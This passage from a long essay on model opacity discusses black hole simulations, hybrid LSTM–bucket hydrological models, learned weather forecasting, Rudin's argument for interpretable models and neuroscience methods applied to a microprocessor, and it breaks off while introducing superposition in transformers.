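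Stein and Raidl conclude from these properties that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", since removing the properties would change how networks learn. But people can understand a process that has these properties. In Stein and Raidl's example of predators and prey, ecologists cannot derive a formula for every hunt, but they have equations for the two populations. In the runoff model, the product ab approaches 0.2 from either pair of starting values, even though a and b end up at different values. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description. Their evidence makes it plausible that nobody can foresee the exact weights of a large network without training it, but it does not establish that broader behaviour, such as slow or unstable training, must remain unexplained.

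They also deny that learning opacity is a matter of cognitive limitation. But one of their tests of understanding is whether researchers can anticipate the main effects of a choice without an exact calculation. This depends on the researchers' abilities and knowledge, so learning opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, as opacity is in Humphreys's definition.

### Simulations of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy

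Doboszewski and Elder use Winsberg's definition in their study of the black hole Sagittarius A*. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, observed it in 2017. Astronomers made an image of it without using simulations of the source. To interpret the image, for example to estimate the black hole's physical properties, they compared the observations with simulations of hot, magnetised plasma in strong gravity.

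In 2022 the telescope's research collaboration tested the simulations against 11 observational constraints. Five came from the telescope's own data on features such as the size and shape of the source, four from other observations and two from how much the source varied over time. None of the standard models met all 11. Without the two variability constraints, two of the models met the rest in every set of simulations. The astronomers also tried less conventional models. Six of these initially met all 11 constraints, but each failed at least one when the astronomers analysed longer runs.

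Doboszewski and Elder call these models opaque because the astronomers could not tell why they had failed the test. Failure alone does not make a model opaque. The models might have lacked some physics, a measurement might have been wrong, the astronomers might have applied a constraint incorrectly, or numerical errors might have spoiled the prediction. The astronomers were testing the simulations and their own beliefs about the black hole at the same time. For M87*, the black hole at the centre of another galaxy, a clear group of models did reproduce the observations.

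A learned method can inherit this problem even if its own workings are fairly clear. PRIMO, for example, finds common patterns in 30,720 snapshots from plasma simulations and uses them to fill gaps in the telescope's data. Researchers affiliated with the telescope used it to produce an image of M87* about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO does not use a deep neural network, and Doboszewski and Elder say that methods of its type are not generally considered opaque. But anyone who applied it to Sagittarius A* would be relying on simulations whose failures nobody could explain, and the true source might be unlike any of the snapshots.

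The risk is smaller for M87*, where the simulations agree better with the data. A version of PRIMO trained on random blobs instead of plasma simulations still reconstructed black hole images accurately, although it needed more patterns. This suggests that the simulations alone do not determine the result. But Doboszewski and Elder do not trust the fine details in PRIMO's sharpest images, because the telescope cannot resolve them and no independent method can check them.

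### Trusting a record of correct results

Durán and Formanek think scientists can be justified in believing an opaque simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely if the machine is reliable, but may be luck if it isn't.

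Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against observations. They can also check whether different models agree, look at how similar techniques have succeeded or failed in the past, and rely on expert judgement.

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate agreement between models. One represented individual people, while the other divided the population into groups connected by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although 5 to 10% more of the population was infected in the simulation with groups. Because both used the same initial conditions, their agreement could not expose a mistake in those conditions.

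A search for asteroids in Hubble Space Telescope images is a simpler case. Doboszewski and Elder report that 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then flagged 2,487 more possible trails, and scientists confirmed 1,701 of them, or 68%. They could do this without knowing how the classifier recognised a trail. But they could not tell from this check how many trails it had missed, because that would require searching the images it had rejected.

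A record of correct results supports trust only in similar conditions. The neural network for clouds in ICON matched January observations as well as the conventional module did, but it performed much worse in July. Doboszewski and Elder therefore ask users of opaque methods to choose varied training data, track possible biases and first test a method where other methods have already given good results. When the method is applied to new kinds of cases, they also want its results to agree with those of independent methods. PRIMO has difficulty meeting the last condition because its training set depends partly on a mass estimate from the original image of M87*, which was made from the same data PRIMO uses.

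Computational reliabilism also faces a regress, because scientists need reasons to trust the methods they use to check a simulation, and then reasons to trust those reasons. Durán and Formanek accept this demand but admit they cannot say where the regress ends. They describe expert judgement as rather weak on its own, yet concede that climate scientists have to rely on it heavily because data for validation are scarce. The theory therefore offers the least reassurance about projections of future climate, for which nobody can have a record of correct results.

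Creel objects to treating opaque systems merely as instruments, because opacity makes it harder for scientists to give explanations and to detect artefacts, which are results produced by the method rather than by the thing under study. CESM2 reproduced the present climate well despite the problem with the ice crystals, which the researchers could find only by looking inside the model.

### Newman's objection

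Julian Newman argues that much of the opacity is the modellers' fault. As Durán and Formanek quote him, "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because a modular structure helps programmers to prevent, find and correct errors. Testing each module separately saves work in the same way as setting the dials of Simon's safe one at a time.

Durán and Formanek reply that good software engineering also creates opacity, because it deliberately hides the details of one part from people working on another. This reply is not strong, because a programmer who needs those details can usually open the module and read them. CESM2's cap on ice crystals supports Newman, because a written record of the cap's purpose, or a test of the new scheme with the old cap in place, might have exposed the conflict much earlier.

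Newman's remedy works best for opacity in the code. Testing modules separately is enough only if they do not affect one another, and in a climate model clouds alter the radiation that reaches the ground, however the code is written. The remedy also does little for a trained network, because programmers can divide the training software into well-tested modules and still not know what the weights represent.

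## Tests of learned, process-based and hybrid models of rivers and weather

When tested on the same rivers, learned models have usually predicted flow better than process-based models, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether they represent soil or snow. Hydrologists hoped that hybrid models, which combine process equations with a learned component, would match that accuracy and have internal workings that people could interpret. Experiments since 2024 suggest that hybrid models only partly achieve this.

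### One network for hundreds of rivers

Modellers used to fit a separate neural network to each river. In 2019 Frederik Kratzert and colleagues trained one LSTM, a network with a memory, on 531 catchments across the United States. It received each catchment's fixed attributes and daily weather, so it could learn how the response to rain differs between a steep catchment and a flat one. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) was 0.759, higher than that of the process-based models in the comparison. Thomas Lees and colleagues later reported a median NSE of 0.88 for an LSTM on British rivers.

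Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket*, repeated both tests with their own LSTM and got NSE values of 0.74 for the American rivers and 0.87 for the British ones. They used a single network, whereas the earlier teams had averaged several. The same kind of model scored higher in Britain, so NSE values are comparable only for the same rivers and years.

For their main comparison, they trained the LSTM on British records from October 1980 to December 1997 and tested it on records from 1998 to 2008. They compared it with the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), a process-based model that represents a catchment as five connected stores. They calibrated the SHM separately for each catchment using two search methods and kept the better result. Across 669 catchments, the median NSE was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.76 for the SHM.

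The SHM has no equations for dams or for water that people take from rivers, which could have put it at a disadvantage. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 60 nearly natural catchments that were large enough for daily data to capture their floods. The LSTM scored 0.88 and the SHM still scored 0.76, so human interference does not explain the difference.

### How a network sets a bucket's parameters

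Acuña Espinoza and colleagues built a hybrid in which an LSTM takes the recent weather and the catchment's attributes as input and produces new parameter values for each day. The bucket model uses these values and that day's rain to calculate the flow.

The modellers give each parameter a permitted range. If o is the network's raw output, then

parameter = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × σ(o)

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a storage time that may lie between 1 and 500 days, an output of −5 gives about 4.3 days and an output of 0 gives 250.5 days. Without these ranges, the network could not find values that made the bucket model work.

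Training works as it does for other networks, except that the computer also traces the error in the predicted flow back through the bucket equations, so nobody has to supply the correct parameter values.

There are physical reasons for letting parameters vary. Dry soil conducts water less readily than wet soil, for example, so a drainage parameter might reasonably change with the seasons. But daily changes can also make up for missing parts of the model. Suppose the true river has the two reservoirs described earlier, and the hybrid has only one bucket. After 100 mm of rain on the first day, the bucket can reproduce the river's flow exactly if the network chooses these release fractions:

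| Day | Water in the single bucket (mm) | Flow from the real reservoirs (mm) | Fraction the bucket must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 90 | 13 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 77 | 12.9 | 0.168 |
| 4 | 64.1 | 11.57 | 0.180 |

A bucket with a fixed release fraction would have its highest flow on day 1. The changing fraction delays the peak, as the second reservoir does in the real river. The bucket's total storage is right every day because the same amount of water has entered and left it as in the real river, but the hybrid has no information about how that storage is divided between the two reservoirs.

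### Buckets in a nonsensical order

To test whether this flexibility removes the physical meaning of the buckets, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues combined the LSTM with three structures and compared the results.

In the first structure, the SHM, rain and melted snow enter the soil store, but when a large amount arrives in one day, part of it goes to a fast-flow store instead. The soil store releases water to two slower stores, one for flow at intermediate depth and one for groundwater. Eight parameters control these movements.

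The second was a single bucket, with one parameter for its storage time and another that scaled evaporation. It conserved water and delayed the flow, but represented almost nothing else about a catchment.

The third structure, called "NonSense", was deliberately wrong. Rain went straight into the groundwater store, then through the intermediate store and finally into the soil, which fed the river.

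| Structure | Median NSE with fixed parameters | Median NSE with an LSTM setting the parameters | The same, on 60 nearly natural catchments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| No buckets (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 | 0.88 |

With fixed parameters, the most realistic structure was clearly best. When the LSTM set the parameters, the single bucket slightly outperformed the SHM, and even the NonSense hybrid beat the ordinary SHM in 60% of catchments. A high score for this kind of hybrid is therefore weak evidence that its buckets resemble the catchment. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues advise against using this score to choose between structures.

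The NonSense structure did constrain the network somewhat. Training pushed the storage times of its first two stores to their lower limits, so rain passed through them as quickly as the limits allowed. Wider limits might have improved its score further, but would also have made the stores less distinct.

Conserving water sometimes made the hybrid less accurate. The version with the SHM had an NSE below zero in 44 of the 669 catchments, compared with 3 for the LSTM alone. Of those 44 catchments, 37 were also the worst for the ordinary SHM, which suggests that their weather data were faulty. If rain gauges miss a fifth of the rain, a model that conserves water will tend to produce too little flow, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct for the missing rain. The LSTM then forecasts better, but the relation it has learned between rain and flow includes the gauges' error and could become wrong if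 someone replaced the gauges.

### A soil-moisture check

A hybrid calculates quantities it was not trained to predict. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained theirs only on river flow, then compared the water in its soil store with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a global reconstruction of past land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86. The soil store also behaved much like the one in the ordinary SHM, with a median correlation of 0.96. The team concluded that an LSTM can operate a well-tested bucket model consistently.

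Other results from the same test make this less impressive. The ordinary SHM also had a correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, so adding the LSTM improved the simulated flow but not the simulated soil moisture. The single-bucket hybrid reached 0.82, and the NonSense hybrid, in which rain reached the soil last, reached 0.85. Rain and evaporation largely determine when soil is wet, and every version received both, so even a poorly structured model can follow the seasonal rise and fall in soil moisture.

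The check also has limits. ERA5-Land is itself the output of a model. It divides the soil into four layers, and the reported correlations are for the layer between 28 and 100 cm deep, which gave the highest values in every case. A correlation does not measure the amount of water, so a soil store that always held half as much as the real soil could still have a correlation of 1.

In one catchment, two of the hybrid's daily soil parameters rose in dry periods and fell in wet ones, which held back water in summer and released it in winter. In another, most parameters jumped from day to day. The LSTM had raised the NSE in this second catchment from 0.73 to 0.90, four times the gain in the first, and Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think the jumps were compensating for processes missing from the SHM.

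Adding more buckets might reduce how much the LSTM has to correct. But Acuña Espinoza and colleagues point out that an LSTM's memory cells already resemble buckets, so a model with many buckets and changing parameters would be much like an LSTM. They found no evidence that combining buckets with an LSTM made forecasts more accurate than using the LSTM alone. The buckets' remaining advantage was access to variables such as soil moisture, and there is another way to get those from an LSTM.

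### Snow and soil moisture in an LSTM's memory

An LSTM trained on river flow has no output for soil moisture, but its memory cells may still contain the information. In 2022 Lees and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small second model that estimates a chosen quantity from the cells' values. A linear probe has the form

estimated soil moisture = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …

where the c's are the values in the memory cells. The researchers leave the LSTM unchanged and fit only the b's, using soil-moisture data. According to Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the resulting estimates had a median correlation of 0.90 with ERA5-Land, higher than the hybrid's 0.86, and were more reliable in the catchments where the hybrid did badly.

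The probe needs some soil-moisture data for fitting, whereas the hybrid needs none. The NonSense hybrid's correlation of 0.85 is a useful baseline for both, because that model reached it with its stores in an absurd order. A successful probe shows only that soil moisture can be calculated from some combination of the LSTM's cells. The LSTM might not use that combination when it predicts the flow.

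In 2019 Kratzert and colleagues found individual LSTM cells whose values rose and fell with stored water, including snow, without using a probe to combine cells. This suggests that training on flow alone can produce something like a snow store, although another LSTM might spread the same information over many cells.

Levinkopf, Morin and Goldman (2026), in *Context-Aware Concept Distillation for Trustworthy Flood Prediction*, tried to describe an LSTM's internal state during high flows in terms of six types of event, such as delayed snowmelt and sudden floods from intense rain. They used 5,203 catchments around the world, and found the six types by grouping the LSTM's predictions according to which inputs had influenced them. A simpler model then estimated the LSTM's predictions from the six types and the catchment's attributes. On data from 2018 to 2020, its estimates had a median NSE of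 0.70 against the LSTM's predictions, compared with 0.60 when an ordinary neural network was used instead.

That score measures agreement with the LSTM's predictions, not with the rivers' actual flow. In a typical catchment, the six types left about 30% of the variance in the LSTM's high-flow predictions unexplained. This LSTM's inputs also included snow and soil moisture, so finding them in its internal state is less surprising than finding them in a network that received only weather.

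### Measuring how much the network compensates

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked for a way to measure how much an LSTM compensates for errors in its bucket equations. If the equations were perfect, constant parameters would be enough, so if the LSTM varies them a lot, that suggests a problem with the equations or the data.

They measured this variation as entropy:

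H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Here p(x) describes how often a parameter takes each value, with its permitted range scaled to 0–1. A parameter whose values are spread evenly over the whole range has an entropy of 0. The entropy is about −2.3 if the parameter stays within a tenth of the range, and about −6.9 if it stays within a thousandth.

They first tested the idea on invented rivers, where they knew the true equations. Real British weather drove a single store with this outflow:

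flow = S^1.2 / 24

S is the stored water, and a third parameter multiplied evaporation by 0.8. A hybrid with the same form of equation recovered all three values, which stayed almost constant, and had an NSE of 1.0.

Hybrids with the wrong equations also fitted the flow almost perfectly, but only by varying their parameters. A linear store holding S mm of water releases S/k per day, so to match the true river, k must equal 24/S^0.2, which is 15.1 days when the store holds 10 mm and 9.6 days when it holds 100 mm. The trained network raised k in low flows and reduced it in high ones. When Álvarez Chaves and colleagues gave the correct model an unnecessary extra parameter, the network set it to zero and recovered the true values of the other three.

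Adding a nearly constant parameter lowers the combined entropy, so the model with the unnecessary parameter appeared better than the true one. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the LSTM's hidden values, of which every model had the same number.

On real British rivers, they found that accuracy came mostly from the network. The buckets often added little and sometimes made prediction harder. In some cases the network set parameter values that cancelled the effect of a store in the bucket model. They consider this useful, because a store that the network repeatedly cancels may not belong in the model.

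An anonymous referee of an earlier version called the topic timely but saw "some logical issues" and doubted that the findings were conclusive (*Review for HESS manuscript*). The invented rivers give the clearest evidence, because their correct equations are known. On a real river, parameters may vary because the equations are wrong, the rain data are biased or the catchment changes with the seasons. Entropy alone can't distinguish these causes, so Álvarez Chaves and colleagues recommend examining how the parameters vary together.

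### Extreme floods and rivers outside the training data

The water stores in a hybrid model might help more in conditions that the training record does not contain. An LSTM of the usual design cannot predict flows above a certain limit, whereas a hybrid adds all the rain to its stores, so a larger storm always supplies more water.

*Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrids, LSTMs and process-based models on extreme floods. The hybrids performed about as well as the LSTMs in most cases. In the most extreme cases, the hybrids had slightly lower errors and could produce higher peaks. This supports the argument for buckets, but the advantage was small and limited to the rarest events, which have little effect on a median score.

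Another way to test a model under new conditions is to apply it to rivers it was not trained on. Ji, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, trained a hybrid on thousands of catchments smaller than 50,000 square kilometres. A neural network set the parameters of HBV, a widely used bucket model, and further equations calculated how the water moved downstream. They then tested the hybrid on 61 large rivers outside the training set and compared it with six global process-based models.

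On 28 large rivers with relatively little human influence, the hybrid's error in average yearly runoff was 32 mm, compared with 62 mm and 75 mm for two of the process-based models. The hybrid was also better at showing which rivers were turning a growing or shrinking share of their rain into runoff, with an R² above 0.4 for these trends, while the established models tended to score below 0.13. One process-based model had a slightly higher NSE for monthly flow than the hybrid, helped by corrections applied after the simulation.

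Trends are a harder test than averages because a model can't reproduce them just by matching each river's usual flow. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning parameters from a lot of data, since HBV's equations do not differ fundamentally from those of its competitors. The comparison is good evidence for setting parameters this way but weaker evidence for HBV's particular buckets, because the NonSense experiment showed how much a network can achieve with bad ones.

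### Networks that conserve water

Instead of attaching a network to a bucket model, modellers can build conservation into the network. Yuan-Heng Wang and Hoshin Gupta introduced a unit of this kind, the mass-conserving perceptron, in 2024. It divides the water in each store into three shares:

storage(tomorrow) = storage(today) × (1 − river share − loss share) + water entering

This is the leaking bucket with a second outlet for losses such as evaporation, except that the network learns the shares. An LSTM cell has independent gates for keeping old memory and adding new information, so the amounts need not balance.

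Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, used one such unit as a soil store and added processes to it step by step. In most versions, curves with a few learned numbers set the shares according to how full the soil was. The network therefore could not set a new value each day, as it could in the hybrids of Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, and this makes the learned curves easier to interpret.

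They trained the models separately on 15 American catchments from different climates and tested them on 2004 to 2014. Their score came from the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE):

KGE = 1 − √[(1 − r)² + (1 − v)² + (1 − m)²]

Here r is the correlation between simulated and observed flow, v is the ratio of their standard deviations and m is the ratio of their means. Farmani and colleagues rescaled the result so that always predicting the mean scores 0 and a perfect simulation scores 1.

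The simplest version had a median score of about 0.62. Making drainage depend on moisture, and adding pore space, a limit on how fast rain can soak in and a simple water table, raised the median to 0.77. The LSTM scored 0.80, but each LSTM was trained on only one catchment, so it could not learn from records of other rivers as Kratzert's did. The 0.03 difference may therefore understate what an LSTM can achieve.

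Farmani and colleagues also report that a mass-conserving model beat the LSTM in 7 of the 15 catchments. For this count they used the best of 20 versions in each catchment. If they chose that version by its test score, as their description suggests, the count favours the mass-conserving models.

Letting water drain below the soil and out of the model raised the simplest version's score from 0.62 to 0.73. Accuracy improved in dry and snowy catchments but fell in those where rain dominates. In the dry catchments the water may seep away, but the drain could also be removing water that should have evaporated. As with the leaking bucket that lost water to deep groundwater, a flow record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so a model that conserves water can still be wrong about where the water goes.

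Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics*, applied mass-conserving units to 513 American catchments with records from 1982 to 2008. They report that the models were about as accurate as LSTMs, and that the appropriate number of stores and flow paths varied between regions. They too trained a separate model for each catchment, and acknowledge that this prevents each model from learning from other catchments' data.

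### Tests with invented weather

Comparisons on historical records cannot cover every condition in which a model may be used. *HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical catchment whose condition is determined by six quantities, such as rain, temperature and soil moisture, each with ten possible levels. That gives a million combinations, and 40 years of daily data can include at most 1.5% of them.

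They also calibrated two bucket models to the same artificial flow record. One conserved water and had an NSE of 0.97. The other lost 15% of its water and still had an NSE of 0.93, which many hydrologists would call very good.

HydroTuring is a set of 37 black-box tests that feed a model invented weather and check its outputs against physical laws. Many of them run a model twice and change one input. For example:

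- If the air is 3 °C warmer and the rain stays the same, runoff must fall.
- An extra storm of 120 mm must not reduce the flow on any later day.
- If the largest storm becomes ten times as large, at least 10% of the extra rain must run off.
- The same month of weather must give nearly the same runoff in steps of a minute, an hour or a day.

Li and colleagues tested 32 models. The 22 process-based models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and the seven AI-based models passed 74%. Among the models that took at least five tests, only three passed them all, and Li and colleagues had included those three as physically exact references. The three passed every test partly because Li and colleagues accept a test only if exact models can pass it.

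Five of the seven AI-based entries were versions of one mass-conserving network, and another was a hybrid based on HBV. The seventh, the only LSTM, had already been trained for flood forecasting and failed 6 of its 11 tests. The other six passed 93 of 122 tests, or 76%, the same share as the process-based models. This is consistent with the idea that built-in water accounting makes a learned model more physically realistic, but one LSTM is not enough to judge LSTMs in general.

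Most failures came from wrong responses to changed inputs or impossible amounts of water in a store, rather than long-term water budgets that didn't balance. Process-based models are therefore not automatically safe to use in new conditions. Almost half of the 1,184 combinations of model and test had no result, mostly because the model did not report a quantity that the test needed. An LSTM that predicts only flow can't fail a test of evaporation, but it also can't be used to check where the rain went.

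### Learned weather forecasts

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a neural network called the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) as a regular service in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather, followed in July. ECMWF reported that the AIFS outperformed the physics-based model on many measures, by up to 20%, and used far less energy to make a forecast. The physics-based model had a finer grid and produced a wider range of outputs.

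The AIFS also depends on physical modelling. It learned from reconstructions of past weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with a physics-based model, and each forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere made in a similar way. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that forecasters could do without physical models.

A network could forecast ordinary weather well by recognising familiar patterns and still respond wrongly to an unfamiliar disturbance. Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested Pangu-Weather, a network developed by Huawei, for this weakness. They disturbed an average atmosphere, which is smoother than the weather on any real day, and compared the network's response with the one expected from theory.

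| Disturbance | Response of the network |
|---|---|
| Steady heating in the tropics | The wind and pressure pattern known from theory, with waves spreading towards higher latitudes |
| A local disturbance on the winter jet stream over the North Pacific | Realistic storms with weather fronts |
| A change in pressure without matching winds | Winds that came into balance with the pressure over about six hours |
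| A low-pressure area over the subtropical Atlantic | A hurricane, if the initial disturbance was stronger than about 5 hPa |

In the Atlantic experiment, removing all moisture from the air prevented the hurricane, as physics predicts, because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour. Hakim and Masanam concluded that the network had encoded realistic physics in all four experiments, and suggested using it to test ideas quickly before running a computationally demanding physical model. The tests show that the network's responses resemble those of the real atmosphere, but they don't show how its weights produce those responses.

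Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, made extremely small changes to Pangu-Weather's starting conditions. In physics-based models such changes grow very quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this rapid growth, but it behaved much more like the physical models when the starting errors were as large as those in real forecasts. A forecaster may therefore never notice the fault, but a scientist using the network to study the limits of prediction would wrongly conclude that there were none.

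## Explaining a learned model from outside and from inside

Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather from outside, by disturbing the starting weather and comparing the forecasts with theory. Other researchers work inside a network, reading the numbers its units produce and changing them during a run. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), Wetzel, Ha and colleagues distinguish functional interpretation, which describes how the output depends on the input, from mechanistic interpretation, which describes the operations in between. A functional account can match nearly every output and still be wrong about the operations. Even when researchers can read every weight, several mechanistic accounts may fit the same network.

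### Changing one input at a time

The rainfall neuron described earlier can serve as a small black box:

output = max(0, today's rain + 0.5 × yesterday's rain − 20)

Suppose an investigator can run it but not read the formula. With 25 mm of rain today and 10 mm yesterday, the output is 10. An extra millimetre today raises it to 11, and an extra millimetre yesterday raises it to 10.5. The investigator can therefore write a simple substitute:

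output ≈ 10 + 1.0 × (today's rain − 25) + 0.5 × (yesterday's rain − 10)

The substitute matches the neuron exactly as long as the neuron's output is above zero. With 10 mm of rain on both days, however, the substitute gives −5 and the neuron gives 0. An investigator who started from those two days would find that an extra millimetre on either day changes nothing, and might conclude that rain has no effect. Wetzel and colleagues call an interpretation local if it concerns a single case and global if it concerns what matters in general. The substitute and the finding of no change are both correct locally, but neither describes the neuron as a whole.

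### A substitute with the wrong reason

Investigators can also fit one substitute to a model's outputs over many cases. Suppose a flood-warning network receives rainfall and soil moisture but not the date. After heavy rain, it issues a warning if the soil is wet. An investigator who doesn't know this fits the rule "warn in winter" to its outputs for 200 heavy storms.

| Season | Soil | Storms | Network | Substitute |
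|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | Wet | 95 | Warning | Warning |
| Winter | Dry | 5 | No warning | Warning |
| Summer | Wet | 5 | Warning | No warning |
| Summer | Dry | 95 | No warning | No warning |

The substitute agrees with the network in 190 of 200 storms, or 95%. But it is wrong about the network's reasons every time, because the season is not one of the network's inputs. The investigator could discover this by running the network on a summer storm with wet soil, but not by collecting more storms in the same proportions.

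Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks something similar happened with COMPAS, the program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, with race among its inputs. The fitted model gave weight to race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. A linear model can't fit a nonlinear effect of age, and may attribute part of that effect to race. Her argument undermines the claim that the fitted model revealed how COMPAS calculates its scores. It doesn't establish that COMPAS is fair, since a program that never receives a person's race can still treat groups differently.

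### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should use models they can follow instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the black box. If a substitute agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the model in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Even when the two give the same answer, they may do so for different reasons, as the flood example suggests.

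Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that a network relies on. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Publishing only the map for the correct answer would give readers false confidence in the network and in the method.

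Complicated models also make user errors more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account separately, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

Her alternative is a model like the one produced by CORELS, a program that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

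share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set to 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, it found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, and a judge can check them in a few seconds.

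Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models are necessarily less interpretable. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed set of data varied by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. She suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

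### Objections to Rudin

Companies object that they earn nothing from a published model, and Rudin sees no way around this except through policy. She also accepts that interpretable models take more expert time and harder computation. She answers the objection that black boxes find hidden patterns by arguing that a well-designed interpretable model might find the same ones, depending on the designer's skill.

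Other critics, two of whom Wetzel and colleagues summarise, think the concept of interpretability is too vague. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* questions the assumption that linear models are inherently interpretable and deep networks are not, and *Against Interpretability* argues that the word is too imprecise to define a problem. Rudin agrees that no single definition works for every field and wants each field to set its own. That is reasonable for researchers, but it would make her proposed rule hard to enforce, because a regulator would first have to decide which models count as interpretable.

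A more serious limitation is that Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. The LSTM was clearly more accurate than the process-based model on British rivers, so hydrologists who insist on a model they can follow may lose accuracy. Rudin says that some interpretability can be built into image recognition without such a loss, but nobody has an interpretable model that can write prose or code as well as a large neural network. People who need that level of performance have to use the neural network, and can only choose whether to try to explain it.

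### Probing for a variable

The simplest method of working inside a network is the probe, which hydrologists used to look for soil moisture in an LSTM. A probe can succeed even for a variable that the network does not use. The flood-warning network does not use the season, but a probe could read soil moisture from its units and predict "winter" whenever the soil was wet, which would be right for 95% of the storms in the table. To find out whether the network uses a variable, the researcher has to change the units and see whether the output changes.

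### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

Neuroscientists recorded from and disabled parts of brains for decades before anyone did the same with large neural networks. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked whether such methods would work on a system that was already understood. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a computer could simulate every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and analysed its activity as it started each game.

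Any computer science student can satisfactorily explain how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out using arithmetic circuits and small stores called registers, and moves on to the next. The methods produced results that did not provide this explanation.

| Method | Result | What the chip's design tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
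| Disable one transistor at a time | Some stopped only one game | Transistors carry out simple steps such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few responded strongly to brightness | The five examples had no direct connection with brightness |
| Test whether past activity in one area helps to predict another | In *Pitfall*, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
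| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

In the second experiment, disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Among the remaining transistors, a researcher who did not know the design might have claimed to find a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The comparison with brightness has the same weakness as a probe, since a transistor can vary with a quantity without helping to calculate it.

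Jonas and Kording concluded that researchers should try their methods on systems with known answers before trusting them on the brain. They accept that results from a processor may not carry over to a brain. They also think the experiment with disabled transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as one sum, instead of starting a whole game. Still, each result in the table looks like an ordinary finding about a brain, and readers can tell which ones are misleading only because the chip's design is known. Researchers studying a large neural network have no such design to check their results against.

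### Splitting activity into features

Most large language models are transformers, networks that read text as tokens (words or parts of words) and predict the next token. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens, and small networks of neurons, called MLPs, then process each token's list separately.

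Single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of them. Two neurons, for example, could represent three topics:

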